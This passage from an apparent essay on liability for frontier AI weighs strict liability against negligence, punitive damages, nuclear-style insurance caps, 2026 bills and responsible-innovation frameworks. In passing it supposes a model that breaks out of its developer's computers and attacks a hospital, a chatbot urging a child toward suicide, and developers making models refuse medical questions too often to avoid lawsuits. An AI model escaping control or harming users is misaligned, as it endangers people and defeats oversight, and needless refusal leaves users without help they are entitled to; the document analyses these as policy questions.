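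Steel agrees that the shipowner should pay but questions Keating's explanation. If the ship had sunk anyway, its owner would have gained nothing from damaging the dock but should still have paid. Gaining from someone else's loss doesn't usually create a debt either. The owner of a good coffee shop owes nothing to the rival whose customers she attracts. You can even benefit from harm you didn't cause. If an out-of-control car hits the car in front of yours, that car may shield you from injury. Steel also doubts that Keating can confine his principle to large enterprises, because people who drive to work also impose risks for their own benefit.

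Steel suggests that the people whose interests made a harmful act permissible should pay for the harm. The captain was allowed to damage the dock because doing so might save the ship, so the ship's owner must pay whether or not the ship survived. Similarly, if someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and kills one, the five owe compensation to the dead person's estate. An AI company may say it is entitled to take risks because AI will cure diseases for everyone. If that is what makes the risk permissible, everyone who stands to benefit should help to pay the victims, perhaps through taxes. If the company relies instead on its own freedom to pursue a profit, it should pay them itself. The company can't justify leaving the whole loss with the people it injures in either case.

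Another critic, Diego Papayannis, worries that Keating turns compensation into a price, like the bill for a meal, so that a company may hurt as many people as it can afford to. Keating replies that strict liability is more demanding than liability for negligence, because a company must pay for harm it could not have avoided as well as harm it caused carelessly. He adds that some harm, such as a death caused by blasting, cannot be repaired, though payment can support the victim's family and stop the company from profiting at her expense.

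Keating is right that a duty to pay does not entitle a company to be careless. But a careful company that pays in full is often allowed to continue doing harm. Because a cement works had already taken every available precaution, a New York court in 1970 let it go on covering its neighbours' land with dust, provided it compensated them. That seems acceptable for dust, but a company's willingness to pay does not show that it may risk killing large numbers of people without their consent.

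### Harm that a company can foresee but not prevent

Some critics of strict liability, including Stephen Perry, argue that responsibility for harm requires control over it. They reason that a person who takes precautions is trying not to hurt anyone, so she hasn't chosen the harm. In *Businesses, Technological Innovations, and Responsibility*, Abbas accepts that responsibility requires choice but argues that careful businesses do have a choice. An engineer who builds one battery-powered car may never have a fire, but a company that sells thousands knows that some will burn however careful it is, and it sells them because it expects to make money.

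Abbas illustrates this with a company that is deciding whether to extract gas by fracking, which can cause earthquakes. It judges projects by their Sharpe ratio, a common measure of how well an investment rewards risk:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − risk-free return) ÷ standard deviation of the return

Government bonds pay a risk-free 2 percent. If the company owns the surrounding land, it will bear the earthquake damage, so it expects a return of 8 percent with a standard deviation of 6 percent. The ratio is (8 − 2) ÷ 6 = 1, and the company rejects the project. If other people own the land, the company expects 10 percent with a standard deviation of 4 percent. The ratio is (10 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2, and the company goes ahead. The ground shakes just as much in both cases, so the project becomes attractive only because the neighbours bear part of the cost. Strict liability would bring the ratio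 back down to 1.

Abbas goes too far in concluding that a company that doesn't pay is using its neighbours as a mere means to profit, because the company earns nothing from the earthquakes themselves. Hurd similarly points out that airlines do not use the people on the ground to cushion a crash. The company's profit is higher because it leaves its neighbours to pay for the damage. This is still unfair, but mainly because, as Keating argues, the company takes the gains while other people bear the losses.

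A critic can also object that foreseeing harm is different from choosing it. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die on the operating table, but they don't choose those deaths. Abbas can accept this distinction and still reply that the harm wasn't merely bad luck, because the company chose the activity knowing it would sometimes cause harm. This reply works for a blasting company that takes on hundreds of jobs, and for a developer that knows its model will sometimes get a dose wrong. It doesn't cover harm that nobody could have foreseen, which Abbas sets aside and which a frontier model may well cause. The patient's claim is also weaker if the developer told her about the risk and she accepted it.

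Strict liability might also discourage useful inventions. Abbas replies that companies can raise their prices, since people should be willing to pay more for a product that does more good than harm. That is plausible for batteries, whose buyers get most of the benefit. But if a model helps scientists discover an antibiotic, most of the people the drug saves will never pay the model's developer anything. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may build too little. Abbas suggests that governments could help buyers with tax rebates, which might solve the problem for medical software. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, it may be better for everyone else if companies are discouraged from building it.

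### Owing an explanation and an apology

The parents of the child whom Williams's lorry driver ran over may want something other than money, such as an explanation or an apology. Kiener (2024) treats the driver as a prime example of strict moral answerability, which means having to answer for harm one caused without fault. He presents the idea as the solution to a paradox, in which three claims are each plausible but cannot all be true. They are roughly that the driver did nothing wrong, that he nevertheless owes the parents an explanation and an apology, and that people owe such things only when they have done wrong. Kiener rejects the third claim.

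We often learn that someone is blameless only from her answer, as in Duff's example of a driver who swerved to avoid a small boy. This counts against some philosophers' objection that strict answerability, or having to answer for what one did even without fault, is a contradiction in terms, presumably because a blameless person has nothing to answer for. Gardner, in *Strict Liability in Private Law*, counts offering a justification or excuse as a way of explaining oneself. He argues that if people can have a moral duty to offer one, it is hard to deny that blameless acts can have unwelcome moral consequences for those who do them.

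Suppose a driver kills a child, and a dashboard camera proves that he could not have stopped. If he refused to speak to the parents, most people would still think that he had failed them. Voyiakis (2020), in *Moral luck, responsibility, and systems of tort liability*, suggests that we distrust a driver who shrugs off an accident mainly because people who have done serious harm shouldn't clear themselves before anyone has looked into it properly. This is surely part of the reason, but it would only account for why he owes the parents an explanation, not why he owes them an apology when the camera has already cleared him. He can tell them how sorry he is that he killed their child without pretending that he should have driven differently.

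The blaster and the developer both owe the people they harmed at least an explanation. The construction company should visit the homeowner and explain what happened, not merely send a cheque. The patient's earlier gains may complicate her claim to money, but she is just as entitled to know why the model recommended that dose and what the developer has changed since. If nobody can work out why, the developer should tell her so. Explaining is a small enough burden that a company can hardly call it unjust, though its lawyers may worry that a court will treat an apology as an admission of fault.

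### Payment without blame

Paying or apologising does not show that a company is culpable. Steel points out that being liable to pay means having a duty or bearing a cost, whereas blame is an act or an attitude. In *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) likewise defends a kind of responsibility that is not necessarily a basis for blame or punishment. A court that orders the careful blaster to pay under strict liability has not found that the company did anything wrong. A large bill does not imply serious fault either. A careful company might owe millions after one unlucky explosion, and a reckless company owes nothing if it happens to hurt nobody.

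Strict liability therefore can't support the argument that makers of dangerous technology deserve more blame than other people. That argument requires an unexcused breach of duty, and a company can owe compensation without breaching any duty. Critics who treat every payment to a victim as an admission of fault also give companies a reason to resist paying.

The duty to pay is nevertheless a special obligation. A stranger who gained control of the epilepsy model today would have to stop it from recommending dangerous doses, but she would not owe the patient compensation for last month's injury. The developer owes compensation because it made the model, sold it and took the profit. However careful it was before the accident, the developer deserves blame if it can pay but refuses, or if it deliberately keeps so little money and insurance that it will never be able to pay.

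## Strict liability for frontier AI: the legal tests, the proposals and the objections

Strict liability, which makes even a careful company pay for harm it causes, may sometimes be fair, but courts and legislators in the United States mostly haven't decided whether it should apply to developing frontier AI. Tort law lets people sue those who injure them, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. For developers to be strictly liable, courts would have to class frontier AI with blasting and other unusually dangerous activities, or legislators would have to pass a new law.

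### From a burst reservoir to the Restatements

The modern doctrine began with *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case about a flooded coal mine. Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir in 1860, and they failed to seal old shafts through which the water later escaped. Rylands himself had not been careless, but Mr Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed two years later, although Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. English judges have since narrowed it further, and in 2003 the Law Lords confirmed that it does not cover personal injury, so a family that lost someone to an engineered disease could not use it.

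American courts took the idea further, especially for explosives. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise the law that has resulted. Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1977) lists six factors for judging whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
2. a likelihood that the harm will be great;
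3. an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens;
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A court weighs these factors together, and an activity need not meet all of them. Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) replaces them with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Neither Restatement binds a court, and many courts still use the six factors. Under either Restatement, a company is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes its activity dangerous. A blasting company is strictly liable for a house its explosion damages, but not for injuring a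 pedestrian its lorry hits on the way to the site.

### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Suppose a developer releases a model even though its tests could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a pathogen. The severity of the possible harm is easy to prove, but the degree of risk is harder to prove because experts disagree widely about it. According to the official commentary on section 520, however, even a slight chance of harm can be enough to make an activity abnormally dangerous when the harm would be as great as that of a nuclear explosion.

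Lawyers would probably argue longest about whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable after a railway tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago. He reasoned that careful people could have prevented the leak, so the threat of a negligence suit was enough. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the attack on Hugging Face, since it found that its usual safeguards would have made such an attack far less likely. But that argument would come close to admitting negligence, because it implies that OpenAI had an easy precaution and didn't take it.

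Amodei's claim that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI would also help developers here, but only if care removes most of the danger. METR thought Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misaligned models. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do.

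Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on which activity a court considers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, because they require so much computing power. He expects more dispute about whether they remain highly dangerous when developers take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will soon spread to many developers, including foreign ones. Developers could also cite the Third Restatement's commentary, which treats supplying electricity and gas as common usage, even though only a few companies do it, because the services reach most buildings in a community. A handful of AI companies likewise supply chatbots to a large part of the population. Weil's argument is therefore stronger for training a new frontier model, which very few companies do, than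 for selling access to an existing one.

The suitability of the location matters a lot for a reservoir above a coal mine but hardly at all for a model that people can reach from anywhere. It might matter for a developer that tests hacking agents on computers connected to the internet. Developers would cite cures and scientific discoveries as evidence of their work's value to the community, and a judge weighing that value would have to settle much of the argument about whether the risk is worth taking. The Third Restatement leaves the activity's value out of its test, so judges applying it would not have to do this.

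Victims of misuse also have a much harder case, because the risk must remain when *everyone* involved takes reasonable care, and a terrorist who asks a model for help with a virus does not. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have usually refused to hold people who sell dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. For guns, the official explanation is that the danger lies in their improper use, not in the sale. The doctrine better fits a model that breaks out of its developer's computers and attacks a hospital, because that is more like a tiger escaping from its owner than a buyer committing murder with a gun.

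### The case for dispensing with proof of fault

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil also uses the example of a pet tiger. If your neighbour's tiger bites off your hand, you can make him pay even if he took reasonable precautions, and Weil thinks frontier developers should be liable in the same way.

One of Weil's reasons is that a negligence suit usually depends on identifying a precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent, he argues, a court can't identify one, so the victim gets nothing. Ramakrishnan answers that the careless act may be the decision to release the model at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaks its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid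 said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there.

Ramakrishnan seems right about the law. A developer that told a jury it had released a model knowing that nobody could make it safe would invite a heavier award rather than avoid one. But his answer leaves some victims uncompensated. If the jury decides that the model's benefits justified the release, the injured person still bears the loss so that others can benefit, which strict liability is meant to prevent.

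Weil also thinks victims will struggle to prove causation. Suppose a developer skips a month of testing and its model later gives someone dangerous advice. To win a negligence suit, the victim must show that the missing tests would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would then have acted differently. Few people outside the company could show that. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. For instance, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have followed a warning.

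Ramakrishnan would go further for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide. A jury could then infer the developer's negligence from what the chatbot did, and some courts might require the developer to prove that it had been careful. This would give many victims most of what they want from strict liability. It would do little for someone hurt by a plausible mistake that a careful developer's model made, but he thinks that developer often shouldn't have to pay.

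### Charging for a disaster that nobody could compensate

Strict liability alone does not make a company pay for a risk of extinction. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) therefore also proposes wider use of punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. Courts normally award them to punish malicious or reckless conduct. When a company's model causes a smaller accident, Weil would use them to charge the company for the catastrophe it risked. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he discusses letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic".

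Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and we value each life at $10 million, which is roughly what American agencies use to evaluate safety rules. The expected harm is

0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion.

Nobody can collect that money after an extinction. But suppose the flaw that might cause extinction also has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that a court could deal with, such as an outbreak that doctors contain. For the company's expected liability to be $80 billion, it must owe $80 billion ÷ 0.01 = $8 trillion if the smaller accident happens. That award would mostly reflect the extinction risk to everyone else rather than the harm to the people the outbreak hurt.

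The difficulty is that no company has $8 trillion to hand over. Suppose this one can pay $1 trillion before it goes bankrupt.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Award needed | Most the company can pay | What it expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $160 billion | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
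| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

Weil's proposal gives the company the right incentive when the smaller accident is fairly likely. When that accident has only a 1 percent chance, the company's expected payment is an eighth of the expected harm. If the company could halve the risks of both extinction and the smaller accident for $20 billion, the expected harm would fall by $40 billion, so the money would be well spent. But the company's expected payment would fall by only $5 billion, so if it cared only about money it would refuse. It would have no financial reason to buy a precaution that reduced only the risk of extinction, because the smaller accident would bankrupt it either way.

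Punitive damages of this kind can discourage a company from taking tiny risks of extinction, but not risks as large as some developers discuss. A 1 percent chance of extinction, a tenth of Hubinger's figure, is worth $800 trillion on the same assumptions, more than six times what the world produces in a year. No award could reflect that, however likely the smaller accident was.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of thousands. In 2003 the United States Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It allowed judges to consider potential as well as actual harm, but an award of $8 trillion for a small outbreak would severely test that allowance. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by charging companies before anything goes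 wrong, though officials would still have to estimate the risk.

### Misuse and lost benefits

Ramakrishnan's own objections begin with what people do with a model after its release. A model might teach programming so well that a novice uses his new skills to empty somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Or a university might carelessly train a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient might suffer as a result. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the original developer pay in both cases, and Ramakrishnan doubts any court would accept this.

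*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and compares AI to electricity. A power company has to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but suing it because a customer misused the current would make no sense. The comparison is reasonable for a programming tutor but much weaker for a model that could help make a virus, because a developer can train its model to refuse one dangerous use and allow all the others, while a power company can't be that selective. Ramakrishnan himself rejects the idea that developers should owe nothing for misuse they could foresee.

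Supporters of strict liability can exclude the programming tutor by limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model's ability to attack a power grid by itself may well qualify, but he asks whether the ability to find flaws in complex software, or in simple software, would too. The sensible way to distinguish these capabilities is by how much harm each is likely to cause and how good the reasons are for releasing it, which courts already consider when deciding negligence.

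He also worries about benefits that the developer can't charge for. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often, even though most people who ask would benefit from an answer. Under negligence, it pays only if its choice was unreasonable.

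Steven Shavell, a legal economist, replies that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit other people. Weil similarly recommends grants, tax credits and prizes for useful kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model responds to the question about doses. A developer that received a billion dollars of public money would still avoid a lawsuit if its model refused to answer. The government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, and he doubts that any agency could run such a scheme.

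This objection is persuasive for medicine and for much of cybersecurity, where a model that finds flaws may help defenders more than attackers. It is weaker for capabilities that could start a pandemic. If strict liability made a developer remove too much of its model's knowledge of how to make viruses more contagious, a few scientists would lose a convenient tool, and the developer could still give them access separately.

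### What developers would rather not know

The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from looking for dangers in its products. If a developer tests its model and finds a problem, it has created evidence a victim's lawyer can use. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying for AI, because the rest of society depends on developers to discover what their models might do.

Under strict liability, a victim would no longer need to prove that the company knew, but evidence of knowledge would still support punitive damages. Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and Ramakrishnan argues that this could encourage a developer to publish its weights. A developer that runs the model itself may have records showing who used it to plan an attack, but if it publishes the weights, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. A developer that publishes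 weights for this reason risks being found careless under negligence, whereas the strict liability rule itself provides no similar deterrent.

Ramakrishnan admits that any kind of liability discourages investigation to some extent. He suggests that legislators could make a developer pay extra if it harms someone after failing to look for the danger or disclose it. After a catastrophe, directors could owe compensation personally if they had never hired independent evaluators. These ideas are promising because failing to investigate would cost developers and directors money.

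### Which rule works better near bankruptcy

Negligence has another advantage when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. A company that takes enough care owes nothing under negligence, so it has a reason to take more care even if it couldn't pay for the disaster. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion, could cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three sets of precautions. In the table, its expected liability is the chance of disaster multiplied by the $5 billion it could lose.

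| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Cost plus expected liability under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Comprehensive precautions would be best for society, but under strict liability the company saves money by choosing basic ones. Under negligence, if the company knows that a court would accept advanced precautions as reasonable, it will take them, because a cost of $50 million with no liability is better than a cost of $60 million.

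Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt either of the better options, but his numbers only partly support this. If courts demanded comprehensive precautions, a company that cared only about money would compare $200 million with $60 million, choose the basic precautions and accept the small chance of bankruptcy. Negligence does better than strict liability here, but the company may still have too little reason to meet the standard even if a judge sets it correctly.

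A company that already expects to lose a large case may become more reckless under either rule. If it is likely to fail anyway, it has little more to lose and may gamble on a stronger model to avoid bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks this could be disastrous in an industry where companies are already racing.

### How nuclear power handled the problem

The American government faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if they might owe the rest. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for one accident at $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government $500 million.

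The cap is much higher now, and the industry funds more of it. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. After a serious accident, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault, so within the cap the system works much like strict liability.

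Each nuclear operator may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their reactors. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants. Sharing liability in this way might also give AI companies a reason to watch one another, and they understand one another's models better than most officials do.

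Japan chose unlimited liability for nuclear operators, but TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, could not pay for the 2011 disaster on its own. Before the disaster, it had to carry only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times as much. The government provided the money to keep TEPCO in business and took control of the company.

Cristian Trout has proposed a version of the nuclear liability system for frontier AI, in which developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests asking whether a frontier developer could pay about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. Insurance on that scale would matter for a small developer with a dangerous model and few assets, but it would cover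 only a fraction of the damage from an engineered pandemic.

A cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, which defenders of the nuclear system tend not to mention. An American reactor operator pays nothing for harm beyond $16 billion, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $200 billion accident than a $20 billion one. This matters less for reactors because a government agency must license every plant and can shut it down, whereas frontier developers would get the cap without needing a licence.

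### Proposals in December 2026

The broadest proposal for strict liability is a model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026). It would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion of property damage. These totals can come from one event or any twelve-month period. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. It exempts users, universities and businesses that only build on the models.

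Victims could claim full damages from any developer that helped make the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. For five years, a developer that published weights would be responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving copies or modified versions of the model. It could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, or use contracts to shift the cost to its customers.

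Because the bill defines its scope partly by the harm that occurs, a court would not have to decide whether finding flaws in simple software is abnormally dangerous. The bill also leaves the programming tutor and the question about medicine to ordinary law. Its weakness is that strict liability begins only once the damage is enormous, when the developer may be unable to pay. A near miss that hurts a dozen people falls below the thresholds, so the bill would not make developers pay for it as Weil wants.

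Members of Congress have made narrower proposals since the summer's break-ins. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. The moral argument for strict liability supports only the civil part, because it justifies payment without blame. Prosecutors should still have to prove that a company was reckless or worse.

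In October Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

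Senate negotiators have been discussing a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could seek to block some models, with federal courts involved. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. That power would do more about extinction than a lawsuit, because a judge could demand the proof only after a disaster. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws, so depending on its wording it might also stop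 states from adopting strict liability.

An older bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn and broken guarantees, as well as under strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

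The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, damage to their property or loss of personal data can claim compensation without proving negligence, but they must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, or the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court may presume the defect or the causal link.

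The directive will help many people injured by a chatbot or a medical program, but it is poorly suited to frontier risks. A developer can normally escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and Weil thinks this is when victims most need strict liability. The directive also doesn't apply to a model that a company only uses internally, and only individual people can claim under it. Either limit would have prevented Hugging Face from using it against OpenAI. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

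### Where liability stops

All these rules work by threatening to make a company pay after something has gone wrong. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, judge the case or pay. Legal liability for $80 quadrillion, the value of eight billion lives at $10 million each, would therefore not further deter a developer that expects to die with everyone else. Executives at such companies already have a very strong reason to avoid extinction, and some of them are building the technology anyway.

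Money can influence the decision only if the company has to pay while people are still alive. Weil's punitive damages would make it pay after a smaller accident, but a disaster may arrive without one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that no commercial insurer can cover an existential risk, and its author has argued elsewhere that the government could charge developers premiums based on the risk of disasters that private insurers won't cover. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax, since nobody could make a claim. At a one-in-a-million risk, an $80 billion premium might make a company reconsider a release. At a 1 percent risk, the company could not pay the premium, so it would amount to a ban.

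Ramakrishnan concludes that, before any harm occurs, the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks and must give independent people the power to check that they do. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities have since begun to appear.

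## Responsible research and innovation: what it asks and how it has fared

A lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe, so what makers do beforehand matters more. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a family of policies meant to get innovators to anticipate the effects of their work, involve the public and change course in response. Its supporters want people to steer a technology while it is still taking shape, rather than look for someone to blame after it has done harm.

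In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why it is hard to steer a technology early, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become expensive. In 1900 planners could have laid out cities so that few people needed a car, but nobody knew how many people traffic would kill. The dilemma is worse for an AI developer that publishes a model's weights, because it can't change the copies afterward.

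### The four demands

The best-known version of RRI comes from a 2013 paper by the British social scientists Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. They defined responsible innovation as taking care of the future by looking after science and innovation together in the present. They made four demands of innovators: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

Suppose a company is designing a cheap drone that sprays crops. Anticipation means that its engineers ask "what if" questions, including unwelcome ones such as what happens if someone fills the tank with nerve agent. They don't have to predict whether anyone will. Reflexivity means that they examine their own motives and assumptions. They may notice that they never discussed misuse because their investors were interested only in the price. Inclusion means talking to farm workers, neighbours and the police while the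 design can still change. Responsiveness means acting on what they learn, perhaps by making the drone spray only over registered fields, or by giving up the project.

Without responsiveness, the other three achieve very little. If the engineers foresee a gas attack, listen to the neighbours and then build the same drone, they have made nobody safer, and are now closer to reckless than negligent because they knew of the risk.

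### Who has to do it

René von Schomberg, a European Commission official writing in a personal capacity, put more emphasis on where innovation should lead. In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, von Schomberg (2013) uses a story from the early 1700s to illustrate an old idea of responsibility, that a dangerous invention is safe if the right person controls it. A Portuguese priest, Bartolomeu de Gusmão, told his king that he had invented a flying machine, and warned that criminals could use it to flee abroad. The king gave him the exclusive right to develop it and threatened to execute anyone who copied it. Modern states let companies sell inventions widely, but first check many of them for safety, quality and effectiveness. Nobody has the job of asking whether a technology is worth having, because governments leave that to the market.

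Von Schomberg wanted innovators and the rest of society to become "mutually responsive", so that innovations would be ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. To decide what is desirable, he looked to the goals in the Treaty on European Union, such as social justice and a clean environment, because democratic governments had agreed to them. His version therefore has more content than the four demands. But the treaty also calls for economic growth and scientific progress, so an AI company and its critics could both cite it.

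The European Commission made RRI more concrete but much narrower. It told its research programmes to promote six themes: public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics and governance. Most of these are good things, but only ethics and governance have much to do with danger, and open access can make a dangerous capability worse. For example, a laboratory that found an easy way to make a virus more contagious would satisfy the open access theme by publishing the method for anyone to read.

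Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) turned the four demands into a framework called AREA, which stands for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. It expects the researchers it funds to consider the wider effects of their work and report any concerns, and it expects universities to support them. The council itself promises to alert the government to emerging problems.

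| Version | What it calls for | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten | Anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness | Innovators, funders and others, collectively |
| Von Schomberg | Innovation directed at publicly agreed goals | Innovators and the rest of society, who share responsibility |
| European Commission | Six themes | Officials who design research programmes and the researchers they fund |
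| EPSRC | Anticipate, reflect, engage and act | Researchers, their universities and the funder |

In all four versions the duty is shared, which makes sense because an engineer can't organise a national debate by herself. But when everyone is responsible, each party can wait for the others. RRI also doesn't explain why makers should bear more of the burden than anyone else. Its main contribution is to turn the general duty of care into definite tasks. A researcher who accepts public money on those terms has agreed to the tasks and so has a special obligation to carry them out, but a company that spends its own money has not agreed to them.

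### The SPICE balloon test

The first serious trial of these ideas was SPICE, a British project to study whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. EPSRC gave it £1.6 million after a workshop in 2010, according to Cressey, in *Canceled*. Most of the work took place at desks and in laboratories, but the team also wanted to fly a balloon a kilometre above the ground and pump 150 litres of water up to it through a hose, to learn how such a balloon and its tether would behave.

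The water was harmless, but critics worried about what the test might lead to, so the funders required the team to pass a review before going ahead. An independent panel chaired by Macnaghten met in June 2011 and applied five criteria. The team had to show that the test was safe and complied with regulations. It also had to explain the project's purpose clearly to everyone concerned, describe possible future uses and their effects, and find out what the public and other interested groups thought of them.

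The panel was broadly satisfied about safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria. In September 2011, the funders postponed the flight shortly before its planned date. Environmental groups were also protesting that the public had been given too little say.

In May 2012 Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, announced that the team had called off the test. He found it hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment, but thought it premature because there were no agreed rules for geoengineering tests. He was also troubled by a patent application for a way of delivering particles by balloon. One of the two applicants was an investigator on the project, and the other had been a mentor at the workshop that led to it. Watson said the team learned the details only a year into the project. The mentor said EPSRC had known that he might have a patent interest, and Cressey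 reports no suggestion that anyone acted improperly.

The delay gave the team time to reconsider, but the review did not stop the test, since the panel never recommended cancelling it and the patent dispute was partly an accident. A review confined to physical safety would have allowed the balloon flight, and the public might have learned afterwards that someone involved hoped to own the technology. The team lost the test and whatever its modellers would have learned from it, but the rest of the project continued.

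Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten present SPICE as an example of their framework in use. They were involved in the review or advised on it, so they are not neutral judges. Still, SPICE is one of the few cases in which RRI clearly changed what scientists did. RRI had this effect because EPSRC was paying for the balloon and could refuse to let it fly.

Nobody had that power over Make Sunsets, an American start-up. In 2022 its founder released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone's permission. The amounts were tiny, but unlike the water in the SPICE test, sulphur dioxide can cool the planet. In response, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments.

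### Ten years inside the Human Brain Project

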